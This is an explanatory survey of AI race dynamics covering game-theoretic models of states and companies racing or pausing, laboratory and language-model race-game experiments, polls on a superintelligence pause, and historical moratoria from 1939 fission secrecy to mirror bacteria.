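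### Four worlds for two states

Companies that lose a market can recover, but a state may fear that losing to a superintelligent rival would be permanent. Roussel and colleagues model two states that each choose once whether to race towards superintelligence or pause to make it safe. Four quantities determine the result:

- the capability gap between the leader and the laggard;
- the winner's advantage, *W*, which runs from 0 (losing safely is as good as winning) to 1 (the winner takes everything);
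- the cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, *C*, measured against a safe victory worth 1;
- uncertainty, σ (sigma), which makes the contest less predictable.

A state that pauses builds a perfectly safe system if it wins. One that races has a better chance of winning, but its system has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe for both states.

If its rival pauses, a state does better to pause as well when

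*C* ≥ (*W* / 0.15)(1 − *e*^(−0.15/σ))*q* − 1,

where *q* is the rival's chance of winning if both pause. Take two equal states with *W* at 1 and σ at 0.1. Racing alone raises a state's chance of victory from 50% to 82%, and the formula gives a threshold for *C* of 1.6. With *W* at 1, losing safely is worth 0. A state will therefore refrain from exploiting its rival's pause only if going from defeat to catastrophe is at least 1.6 times as bad for it as going from victory to defeat. A second formula covers a rival that races. For equal states it gives a threshold of 8.9, above which each would pause even if the other did not.

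Roussel and colleagues call the possible results "worlds". In Preemption, both states race. In Trust, either both pause or both race, depending on what each expects the other to do, as in a trust dilemma. In Safe Harmony, both pause. In Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard races. The table applies the paper's formulas to two cases, again with *W* at 1 and σ at 0.1. In the case with a gap, the leader would win 88% of the time if both states paused.

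| Cost of catastrophe, *C* | Equal states | Leader ahead by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Preemption | Preemption |
| 2 | Trust | Subversion |
| 5 | Trust | Safe Harmony |
| 10 | Safe Harmony | Safe Harmony |

In Subversion, the leader pauses but the laggard does not follow its example. At a cost of 2, the leader prefers to pause whatever the laggard does, because it will probably win anyway and has much to lose from an accident. The laggard prefers to race because racing against a paused leader raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%, which is worth a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins. The leader knows this and still pauses, since it would be more dangerous for it to race too. As in a prisoner's dilemma, verification alone would not change the laggard's choice, though a greater fear of catastrophe could.

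The model's results depend heavily on the 15% risk it assigns to racing. Roussel and colleagues base this figure on surveys in which between 38% and 51% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance to extremely bad outcomes, such as a permanent loss of human control. The surveys did not cover how much of the danger comes from racing, or how much a pause would remove. The model assumes that all of it comes from racing and that a pause would remove all of it. If racing carried a risk of 5% instead, the cost at which equal states would honour a mutual pause would rise from 1.6 to 2.9. If a pause removed only part of the danger, states would have less reason to choose one.

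The label on the fourth variable is also misleading. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their formulas one state always builds it. σ actually measures how far luck can overturn a lead, which is roughly the inverse of a race's decisiveness in the work of Emery-Xu and colleagues. Roussel and colleagues' finding that uncertainty favours a moratorium is therefore about unpredictable contests, and it does not show that states would pause because they doubted that anyone could succeed.

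They conclude that a moratorium may serve states' interests sooner than people commonly assume, because polls and government actions suggest that the perceived cost of losing control is rising. The model does not measure *C* for any actual government. It also treats each country as a single decision-maker, although they acknowledge that a governing party facing an election may have priorities other than long-term survival.

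Two of the seven authors, Risto Uuk and Anthony Aguirre, work at the Future of Life Institute, which published the *Statement on Superintelligence* and campaigns for a prohibition. Anyone can check the formulas, so the affiliation matters more for the choice of 15% and the interpretation of public opinion. Another author, Leonard Dung, also wrote for *Against racing to AGI*, so the two papers are not wholly independent arguments for restraint.

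### Which game are they playing?

The LessWrong post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* sums up the popular case against a pause as "if we don't build it, then they will" and disputes that this reasoning describes the real situation. Abraham and colleagues show that a single model can produce either a prisoner's dilemma or a different game.

In the one-round version of the model, the country that gets AGI first receives *A* and the other receives *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the cautious country's chance falls to *x*. Acceleration by either country causes both an expected harm of *c*. The gain from accelerating alone, before subtracting this harm, is therefore (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), and the game is a prisoner's dilemma if this gain exceeds *c*.

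Suppose that *A* is 100, *B* is 40 and *x* is 0.3. Accelerating alone gains a country 0.2 × 60 = 12. If the expected harm is 5, each country accelerates whatever the other does. If the harm is 20, each prefers caution as long as the other is cautious, and the game becomes a trust dilemma. Unlike in Fudenberg and Koh's model, mutual acceleration remains an equilibrium however large the harm, because once one country has accelerated, the other suffers the full *c* whether or not it follows, and following improves its chance of being first.

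In other recent models, enough risk can also change what rivals choose. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that adding cumulative risks such as misuse and misalignment could create conditions for cooperation. A two-player game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) has the same three regions as Fudenberg and Koh's model. If the players can only be always safe or always unsafe, both are unsafe when the maximum risk is below about 52%, and both are safe when it is above about 92%. In between, either outcome is stable. The cutoffs differ widely between models because they depend on invented rewards, so none of them can be used to estimate how dangerous AI must be before rivals will stop.

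The case for racing, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reconstruct it, rests on four assumptions:

- AGI is feasible soon.
- Whoever controls it first gains a decisive strategic advantage.
- A country's security depends on who that is.
- Some rival is racing already or is likely to.

They begin with a prisoner's dilemma in which each side gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one side races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. They then change these values one at a time.

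Their longest argument is that a mutual race is dangerous, and they lower its payoff from 2 to 1 to reflect this. Besides misaligned AI, they describe AI that makes nuclear deterrence less stable. For example, better surveillance could reveal the positions of missiles and submarines and make a first strike more tempting. They add that an aligned AGI would not remove dangers such as misuse or a rival's preventive war. But even with a mutual race worth only 1, each side still gets more by racing, whatever the other does.

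Next, and more importantly, they lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3 because they doubt that the winner would dominate. A state whose AI was one step ahead might gain little, and might need to be many steps ahead to overpower a rival. The rival could also steal the leading model or sabotage the project. This change makes racing alone worth no more than mutual restraint. Finally, they raise mutual restraint to 5 because cooperation could bring shared safety research, common rules and a lower risk of war. Only this last step produces a trust dilemma, and it assumes that cooperation works, which is part of what the two sides would have to achieve.

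*The Manhattan Trap* also describes a trust dilemma, but starts from nearly the opposite assumption, that the winner would gain a decisive military advantage. Besides the dangers of war and loss of control, Katzke and Futerman point to espionage. The leader's work helps a rival keep up if the rival can steal the technology, and gives it more reason to attack if it cannot. Even if a democracy won, the few people who controlled the system would hold overwhelming power, and the country might not remain a democracy.

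Neither argument fully answers the case in which a country wins a commanding lead through steady progress, with systems it can control, and without provoking a war. Racing while others held back would then be very attractive, and the prisoner's dilemma would return. Katzke and Futerman think this case is unlikely, because other states would see a slow lead coming and either catch up or intervene. The model does not show whether those states would intervene against a nuclear power, so that remains a matter of judgement.

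Supporters of racing can also accept that an accident would be terrible but argue that a rival's victory would be just as bad. *The Manhattan Trap* illustrates this argument with numbers. Suppose the United States is about to build superintelligence and thinks there is a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States holds back, and it considers Chinese dominance as bad as a loss of control. Holding back is then twice as likely to lead to the worst outcome, so a government that puts its own survival first will build.

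The reply is powerful because it removes the assumption that restraint depends on in the other models, that catastrophe is much worse than defeat. In the 2013 race model, the reply amounts to an enmity of 1. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, it sets *C* to 0 while the winner takes everything, and two equal states then race. Fudenberg and Koh's results do not address it, because the worst harm a company in their model can suffer from its rival is lower profits.

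The reply depends on China's 20% staying the same whatever the United States does. If an agreement brought it below 10%, holding back would be the safer choice even for a government that feared Chinese dominance as much as extinction. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make the same point. They take no position on whether a state should race against an opponent certain to race regardless, but they think no opponent is certain to race, and that racing makes an opponent more likely to do so. In 2025, they argued that states were not yet in a full race, because governments had invested only modestly in the most advanced systems and researchers were still moving between countries.

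An agreement that lowered the 20% would require both governments to see the danger. Abraham and colleagues assume that both assess it the same way. Suppose instead that, with their payoffs in the example above, one country puts the expected harm at 20 and the other at 5. The sceptical country accelerates whatever its rival does. The worried country, knowing this, does better to accelerate too, although it would have kept any agreement that its rival kept.

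## Experiments and surveys: how people act in race games and what they say about a pause

The players in the models above always choose what is best for themselves. Real people may trust or fear a rival more than is justified, or simply copy the rival's last move. Researchers have studied this behavior by paying volunteers to play games in which rushing is both profitable and dangerous. Pollsters have asked AI researchers and the public about the risks of AI and about stopping its development.

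### Playing an AI company for money

For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited 471 people online, and 340 of them completed the study. Each played a company in a technology race against one other person. In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved them forward by 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moved them forward by 1.5. Unsafe also earned 2 or 2.4 points a round, depending on the rival's choice, while Safe earned 0.6 or 1. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player further ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who were level shared the prize.

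In Domingos and Han's experiment, only the winner risked a setback, which wiped out everything that player had earned in the race. They set a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, and multiplied it by the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe. With a maximum of 60%, for example, a winner who chose Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of a setback. Losers kept their points from the individual rounds, however they had played.

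The table shows a player's average earnings in points under these rules. It assumes that the race lasts nine rounds, the average length, and that players never change their choice.

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Unsafe against a Safe rival | Safe against an Unsafe rival | Both Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 5 | 61 |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 5 | 27 |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 5 | 7 |

At 10%, Unsafe is the better choice whatever the rival does. At 60% and 90%, the payoffs in the table create a trust dilemma, in which two players who trusted each other would have earned 59 points each.

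Few pairs managed it. From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but they found no difference. They added the 10% group later, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group. When they adjusted for differences like this, and for the influence that paired players have on each other, the effect of the risk level was no longer statistically significant.

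The rules help to explain why people took so many risks at 90%. Against a rival who always chose Safe, a player could win with a single Unsafe move in nine rounds, at a risk of only 10%. That was worth about 99 points on average, compared with 59 for a tie. If the rival responded with one Unsafe move, they tied again, but each now had a 10% risk and average earnings of about 54 points. Teams in the 2013 race model undercut each other in the same way. The 52% and 92% cutoffs given earlier for this game therefore apply only to players who cannot mix Safe and Unsafe moves.

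The rival's last move predicted a player's behaviour better than the level of risk did. Among players who had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe in the next round were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe rather than Safe. In Domingos and Han's preregistered analysis, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, the odds were only 1.3 times as high, and the result narrowly missed statistical significance. Players also chose between gambles beforehand, as a measure of their general taste for risk, and those who avoided risky gambles were about as likely to cut corners in the race as those who liked them.

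The finding in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe development, has weaker support. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, those who were further ahead were less likely to switch to Unsafe. This result is barely statistically significant when the analysis includes the player's opening move and not significant otherwise. For players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect is reversed, with more unsafe play among those in front. Earlier contest experiments support the general idea, since people often took more risk when they were unlikely to win or when the winner took most of the prize.

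The experiment had no condition without a rival, so it cannot show how much of the risk-taking came from competition. Domingos and Han also found the effect of the rival's last move only after their original predictions had failed, so further experiments need to test it. Finally, a setback in the experiment harmed only the winner. Frontier developers who took the same chances would risk other people's safety as well as their own, which might make some of them more careful and others less.

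### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the same game, each against copies of itself. The team, which included Domingos and Han, compared the models' choices with those of the 340 people. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The models' rates ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 at 22% and Claude Opus 5 at 33%.

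A model whose average was close to the human one could still play differently from people. Pham and colleagues found eleven common patterns of play, which covered about 87% of the games, and people used all eleven. About 95% of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three mostly safe patterns. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%, so it followed the payoff table much more closely than people did.

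The researchers also varied how they described the executive each model was playing. Changing the description from very cautious to very fond of risk raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. A company that asked such a system whether to race would therefore get an answer that depended heavily on how it phrased the question.

Unsafe play did not rise steadily with the number of players. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16% of the time with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five. This is only weak evidence against the theory that crowded races are more dangerous, because adding players also changed the payoffs and the length of the instructions.

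It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested a small model outside the seven, Qwen2.5-7B. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but correctly worked out the next state of the race only 22% of the time. Stronger models may do much better, but a sensible-looking move doesn't prove that a model has followed the game.

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 AI models on one-off decisions, using short stories with the structure of a standard game. In one story, a defence minister decides whether to limit autonomous weapons while a rival decides the same thing. In stories built as prisoner's dilemmas, both sides cooperated 47% of the time on average, ranging from 2% for xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast to 98% for Claude 4.5 Opus. When given only the payoffs, without a story, the models defected about 91% of the time.

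Trust dilemmas should have been easier, since both sides do best by cooperating and each model was in effect playing itself, but the models reached the best joint outcome only 57% of the time. A trusted mediator who privately recommended an action to each side helped most across all the types of game Cobben and colleagues used, raising the share of best joint outcomes by 31 percentage points. However, the models were only told that such a mediator existed, while rival states would first have to find one they both trusted.

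### A danger point that nobody can locate

Unlike the companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model, real developers do not know exactly where the safety threshold lies. Experiments on climate change suggest that this kind of uncertainty alone can destroy cooperation.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, had 500 students in Germany play in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group, but if the group bought too few, each member lost €15. Some groups knew that they needed exactly 150 chips. Others knew only that the number lay in a range around 150, and a virtual wheel picked it after they had bought their chips. Before buying, each student announced how many chips they intended to buy, but the announcement was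 not binding.

| Chips needed | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Students who kept their pledge |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | none | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | none | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | none | 18% |

Cooperation collapsed between the second row and the third, as the theory predicted. Suppose the rest of the group buys its share of the chips needed for complete safety, and one student considers buying one expensive chip fewer. That saves €0.95, the price of the chip minus the €0.05 it would have returned. If the range is 10 chips wide, the missing chip raises the chance of disaster by one in ten, an expected loss of €1.50 (a tenth of €15), so the student should buy it. If the range is 20 chips wide, the chance rises by only one in twenty, an expected loss of €0.75, and the student does better to keep the money. The break-even width is 15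 / 0.95, or about 15.8 chips.

That last chip still benefits the group as a whole. At a width of 20, it costs €1 and saves ten people €0.75 each in expected losses, a total of €7.50. Uncertainty has turned a trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma, although the size of the disaster and the average number of chips needed to prevent it are unchanged.

A frontier developer considering a slightly more capable system is in much the same position as the student with the last chip. If everyone knew that systems beyond a certain level would escape control, a developer at that level would have a strong reason to stop. But if the danger could begin anywhere in the next several generations, each new system adds only a small chance of disaster and is almost certain to bring in revenue. Every developer can reason this way at every step until one of them builds a system that escapes control.

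Uncertainty about how bad the disaster would be matters less. Barrett and Dannenberg cite their earlier experiment, in which uncertainty about the size of the loss did not affect cooperation. If the same is true of AI, finding out which capabilities are dangerous would help an agreement more than settling whether the worst outcome is a very large accident or human extinction.

The break-even width depends on the stakes, so the experiment does not show that developers must know the danger point to within a few per cent. If the loss had been €150 instead of €15, the break-even width would have been 158 chips, and by the same reasoning even the groups in the bottom row could have sustained cooperation. A developer that expects to lose everything in a catastrophe can be quite uncertain about the danger point and still prefer to stop, although a large enough prize for going ahead would reverse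 that preference.

Another difference from the experiment makes restraint harder in AI. A generous student could buy extra chips to make up for a selfish one, but if a single developer builds an uncontrollable system, the caution of all the others cannot make up for it.

Better tests for dangerous capabilities might narrow the uncertainty as developers approach the danger. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, studied whether such a warning can help groups cooperate after they start without knowing exactly how much they must contribute. They gave 240 people at an Australian university $40 each and had them play in groups of six over ten rounds. A group whose total contributions fell short of a target lost 90% of whatever its members had left. Some groups knew that the target was $120, while the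 others knew only that it lay between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some of the groups that had been given only the range received an unexpected announcement that narrowed it to within 30% or 10% of $120.

Without a warning, 30% of the uncertain groups contributed at least $120, compared with 90% of the groups that knew the target. The less precise warning raised the figure only to 40%. The precise warning raised it to 70%, although with ten groups in each condition, the difference from 30% could be due to chance. But average contributions were significantly higher after the precise warning than without a warning. Only two of the ten groups that received the precise warning contributed the $132 ($22 a person) that would have made them completely safe.

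People in this experiment were also less selfish than theory predicted. Groups facing the full range of uncertainty contributed $101 on average, while self-interest alone would have led them to give about $11. Their contributions gave them an average chance of about 42% of avoiding the loss. Uncertainty made cooperation inadequate but did not end it. Hurlstone and colleagues note that groups in other studies contributed more when they faced an uncertain threshold than when there was no threshold.

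An experiment by Tavoni and colleagues resembles a race with a clear leader. In the opening rounds, three players in each group of six had to contribute heavily while the other three paid nothing, which left those three richer. Players then chose their own contributions. When they could not communicate, the richer players kept giving less. When they could announce planned contributions, the richer players pledged to make up the difference, the poorer ones believed them, and many more groups avoided disaster. However, these players knew the total they had to reach, and pledges were much less reliable in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment, where players did not know it.

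### Role-play with spies and elections

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing exercise about the development of very powerful AI. Teams represent the United States, China and large technology companies in both countries. Unlike players in a laboratory game, participants can steal a rival's work or send in the navy. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) summarises what the three senior facilitators remembered of 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024.

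The technology companies generally ended up in a race. They stressed safety when talking to governments and often neglected it internally. Cooperation usually happened only when a government imposed it. Even after the teams agreed to slow down and focus on safety, they found it hard to trust one another, and deception was common. Theft of AI models or of the methods behind them was among the most frequent events. The losing side often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its system, which Katzke and Futerman feared states would do. But the outcomes that the facilitators considered good for humanity almost always involved coordination between rivals.

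This evidence is weaker than that from the experiments because it consists of the recollections of people who ran the exercise and includes no count of how often each thing happened. The exercise places players in race-like conditions from the start, and one of its stated purposes is to raise awareness of catastrophic risk, so it is no surprise that players raced and that the races ended badly. It is more informative that players who had negotiated a slowdown still could not tell whether the others were keeping to it, which is the problem that verification is meant to solve.

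### What researchers and the public say

Abraham and colleagues' model assumed that both sides assess the danger in the same way, but AI researchers disagree about it. Roussel and colleagues put the typical estimate of the chance of human extinction at around 5%. Their 15% risk figure drew on a survey of more than 2,700 researchers, roughly half or more of whom gave extremely bad outcomes a chance of less than 10%. If the heads of rival companies differ as much as researchers do, the least worried may see no reason to join a pause that the others want.

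These answers concern risk, and a person can believe in the risk without wanting a pause. A researcher who puts the chance of disaster at 10% might still oppose one because slower progress would delay medical advances, or because a less careful developer might take the lead. In May 2023 the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, that called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement did not call for a pause, so they could sign it and still continue developing AI.

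The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, asked for a stop. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI research, and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, objected that if the United States stopped alone it would "hand an enormous advantage to China". This is an argument against a one-sided halt, and it leaves open what the United States should do if China were willing to stop too.

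Polls suggest that most Americans share the signatories' view. In polling by the Future of Life Institute, 64% agreed that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. The institute is not neutral, and it has funded Han's research on race games. However, Roussel and colleagues note that a Reuters/Ipsos poll supported the result. In 2023, about 60% supported the institute's earlier call for a six-month pause on training the most powerful systems. A YouGov poll that year found that 43% were at least somewhat concerned that AI might cause human extinction.

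Roussel and colleagues present these polls as part of their evidence that concern is rising. The figures do not establish a trend, because the questions differ. A six-month pause would have stopped work that companies were already doing, whereas a ban on superintelligence concerns something that did not yet exist. People can also easily agree that a dangerous technology should be safe before anyone builds it. A harder question would be whether they still favoured a ban if it raised prices, delayed treatments or allowed another country to go ahead. With those conditions attached, support might fall less for an international agreement that bound everyone than for stopping alone.

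### Wishes, pledges and choices

The 64% of people who want superintelligence held back may well mean it, even though 56% of moves in the race game were Unsafe. The poll and the game involved different people and measured different things. Poll respondents said what everyone should do, while each player chose a move without knowing the other's choice. Somebody could sincerely want a binding ban and still race without one. Hassabis and Amodei took that position when they said they would prefer a pause if their competitors joined it.

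The pledges in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment are a better test, because the same people stated an intention and then acted. The researchers assigned students to the groups at random, so those who knew the target were presumably no more honest than the rest. Yet 98% of them kept their word, compared with 18% of those facing the widest range of possible targets. The students kept their promises when it was also in their own interest. A non-binding promise from an AI company is likewise more believable if the company would be worse off for breaking it.

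How often volunteers choose Unsafe for a £2 prize is very weak evidence of how often a company would. An executive may have billions of dollars at stake, which favours racing, but might also expect to die in the disaster, which favours caution. Companies and governments also do not decide as individuals do. A chief executive answers to investors who want growth and employs safety staff who may object or resign. A president has intelligence agencies to watch a rival, and also has to think about the next election. The tendency to match a rival's unsafe move may well carry over to companies and governments, since it requires only a fear of being left behind, but no experiment has tested this.

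Polls are limited in a different way, because the people answering them do not control the AI laboratories. Public support can make it easier for a government to impose a moratorium at home, but the government still would not know whether another country would follow. An American poll provides no evidence about what Chinese leaders want.

The laboratory games are too pessimistic in some respects. Most of the players were anonymous, and they could not sign contracts or punish anyone who broke a promise, whereas states can do both. Barrett and Dannenberg argue that when fear of crossing an uncertain threshold is too weak to deter countries, they need agreements that include penalties. Their example is the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, which uses trade restrictions to enforce its terms.

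## Past moratoria on dangerous research: which held and which broke

Scientists and governments have tried to halt dangerous work when careers, industries and national security were at stake, whereas the volunteers in the race games stood to win a few pounds. Some of those scientists and governments could also enforce the halt. Six attempts since 1939 differ in who had to stop, what they gave up, how others would have noticed a breach, and what would end the halt.

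### A secret that one laboratory would not keep

In January 1939, news reached New York that a neutron can split a uranium atom. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee physicist there, saw that if each split released more than one new neutron, a chain reaction might follow and make a bomb possible. He wanted physicists outside the dictatorships to stop publishing their research so that Germany could not learn from it, but he did not ask anyone to stop the research itself. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* reconstructs the attempt from letters, telegrams and interviews.

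Under Szilard's plan, authors would still send their papers to journals to secure their claim to a discovery, but the journals would delay printing until it was certain that publication would do no harm. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Leading British physicists promised support, as did a competing group in Washington. Niels Bohr doubted that the plan could work but went along with it. Enrico Fermi, whose first response to secrecy had been "Nuts!", agreed to follow the majority.

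Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris refused to join the secrecy pact. Joliot disliked secrecy on principle, and his team found it hard to believe that everyone would keep the pact, since it was unprecedented and, as far as they knew, only two refugees were promoting it. The team might also struggle to raise money for nuclear power if others published first. The secret seemed to be out already, because an American news service had wrongly reported that the Washington group had announced the same discovery.

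On 22 April 1939 the French published their estimate that each fission releases between three and four neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5). Physicists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and both countries began official research programmes. Anyone who read the journal could see that the French had not joined the plan to keep such results secret, but punishing them could not have made the number secret again. As in the unilateralist's curse, one group's refusal was enough to defeat the plan.

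A year later, a similar plan worked. In the spring of 1940, Fermi's group found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it a suitable material for a reactor. George Pegram, a senior physicist at Columbia University, asked Fermi to keep the result quiet, and Fermi did. German scientists later mismeasured carbon's absorption, gave up on it, and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, but never obtained enough of it. In June, Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin began persuading journal editors to send him every paper on fission before publication. His committee held back the sensitive ones, which he expected to publish eventually with their original dates. Within weeks the committee controlled what American physicists published on fission, without any government involvement.

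Much had changed since Joliot's refusal. German troops were defeating France, and scientists in the warring countries had already stopped publishing such work. Breit also had a post at the National Academy of Sciences, and the editors who handled nearly every important paper cooperated with him. Even so, the *Physical Review* printed a letter that June describing the first step towards making plutonium, a bomb material. The two scientists who wrote it had not seen the connection with fission, so they did not know they were revealing a secret.

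### Bombs that others could hear and germs that nobody could see

The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 covered only three countries, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union. At the end of March, the Soviet Union announced that it was halting its tests, which put the US government under great political pressure, according to the National Security Archive. Before deciding whether to follow, the American and British leaders agreed with Nikita Khrushchev to hold a conference of experts on how to monitor a ban. From November, all three countries refrained from testing while they negotiated a treaty.

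Time reported that the halt seriously hindered American research on compact weapons with less fallout, and that President Eisenhower overruled the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission when he extended it by two months in 1959. The treaty talks stalled over inspection. The Soviet Union had accepted in principle on-site inspections to check for underground tests, but would not say how many it would allow. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* attributes this to Soviet leaders' fear that inspectors would discover how vastly they had exaggerated their stock of deliverable weapons. So Khrushchev's boasts about missiles, which had hurried the Americans into building more of their own, also made an agreement harder to check.

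The halt in nuclear testing had lasted 34 months when the Soviet Union began a large series of atmospheric tests on 1 September 1961. The United States set off a small underground explosion two weeks later. In his announcement, President Kennedy said that the Soviet Union had resumed testing "without warning but after a great deal of preparation" (quoted in Realtime 1960s, *U.S. Resumes Atomic Testing with Underground Blast in Nevada*). Preparations could be hidden even though the explosions could not, so a country that prepared in secret gained a head start over one that had taken the halt at face value.

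After the collapse, public fear of fallout helped bring about the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963. The Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty* describes it as covering tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. The treaty left out underground tests, the kind that had required inspectors.

The Biological Weapons Convention, signed in 1972 and in force from 1975, had no inspections. Leitenberg (2014) told a committee of the US Congress, in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, that Britain's draft had included on-site inspection and a ban on research, but that American and Soviet negotiators removed both. The United States announced the end of its weapons programme in 1969 and had destroyed its stocks by 1972. The Soviet leadership, however, approved a massive expansion of its programme at the end of 1971, a few months before the signing.

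The Soviet biological weapons programme grew to between 40 and 50 facilities, some of them under a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. At least seven or eight plants were ready to make thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order. In October 1989 the director of one of the main laboratories defected to Britain and described the work. American and British leaders and officials then pressed Moscow about it as many as fifteen times in little more than a year, but Mikhail Gorbachev repeatedly denied that the programme existed. Boris Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992. Three military laboratories were still closed to foreign inspectors when Leitenberg testified in 2014.

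US agencies used a double agent to tell Moscow, falsely, that the American biological weapons programme continued in secret. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* raises the possibility that this strengthened an existing Soviet suspicion that the Americans were cheating. Leitenberg interviewed former Soviet officials and scientists and concluded that it had no effect on the Soviet decision to cheat. If he is right, the Soviet Union acted like a player in a prisoner's dilemma, and proof of American honesty would not have changed its choice. Inspections of Soviet sites might still have changed it, by making it harder to cheat without consequences.

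### Three pauses in biology

In July 1974, eleven American scientists asked colleagues worldwide to put off two types of experiment in gene splicing, which joins DNA from different organisms. One type would give bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and the other would insert DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses. They asked colleagues only to think carefully before inserting other animal DNA. They explained in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974) that they were worried because researchers were putting the new DNA into *E. coli*, a bacterium that commonly lives in the human gut and can pass genes to other bacteria.

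Berg and colleagues admitted that the danger was possible rather than demonstrated, and that the deferral might mean some worthwhile experiments never happened. It was to last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or found ways to contain them. Berg and colleagues also asked for an international meeting early the next year, so everyone who waited knew roughly when the deferral would be discussed again.

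Many scientists protested, but they all observed the pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Nobody inspected laboratories, so this shows only that no breach came to light. But academic biologists had little reason to break the pause in secret, because they were rewarded for publishing their experiments. In February 1975, participants at the Asilomar conference in California agreed that research could proceed under strict guidelines.

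Paul Berg, who led the effort to pause recombinant DNA research, wrote in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA* (2004) that researchers had since carried out hundreds of millions of these experiments without any documented harm to public health. He credited the pause with winning public trust, because the people raising the alarm had the most to lose from a halt. He doubted that the same approach would work for later disputes, such as those over embryonic stem cells and genetically modified crops, where economic interests and moral conflicts were stronger. According to *Distillations*, a journalist asked Berg in 1977 whether he would make the same decision again, and he replied that he did not know.

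In October 2014, the US government paused new funding for some gain-of-function research, which makes a pathogen better able to cause disease. It needed nobody else's consent to do this. The pause covered projects likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible through the air among mammals. It allowed exceptions for urgent public health or national security needs, and the government could only encourage privately funded researchers to join (U.S. Government, 2014). The government expected to end the pause in less than a year by adopting a new policy.

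The NIH's pause on funding gain-of-function research lasted 38 months. Its *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) replaced the pause with a government review of risky proposals before funding decisions. The pause had affected 21 projects, 10 of which received exceptions, according to the agency's director, Francis Collins, in Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over*. Officials could enforce the pause because they controlled the money, but people still disagree about what it covered. U.S. Right to Know's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*, published by an advocacy group, describes coronavirus experiments that the agency judged the pause did not cover. Some of the resulting hybrid viruses later proved more harmful in mice with certain human genes.

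The newest case concerns mirror bacteria, which do not exist yet. Many molecules of life come in left- and right-handed forms, and living things use almost exclusively one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms, so immune systems and natural predators might fail to recognise it. In December 2024, 38 scientists from nine countries argued that nobody should create one unless compelling evidence emerged that it would not be extraordinarily dangerous. The WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) states that mirror life has few foreseeable benefits, because chemists could make useful mirror molecules without it.

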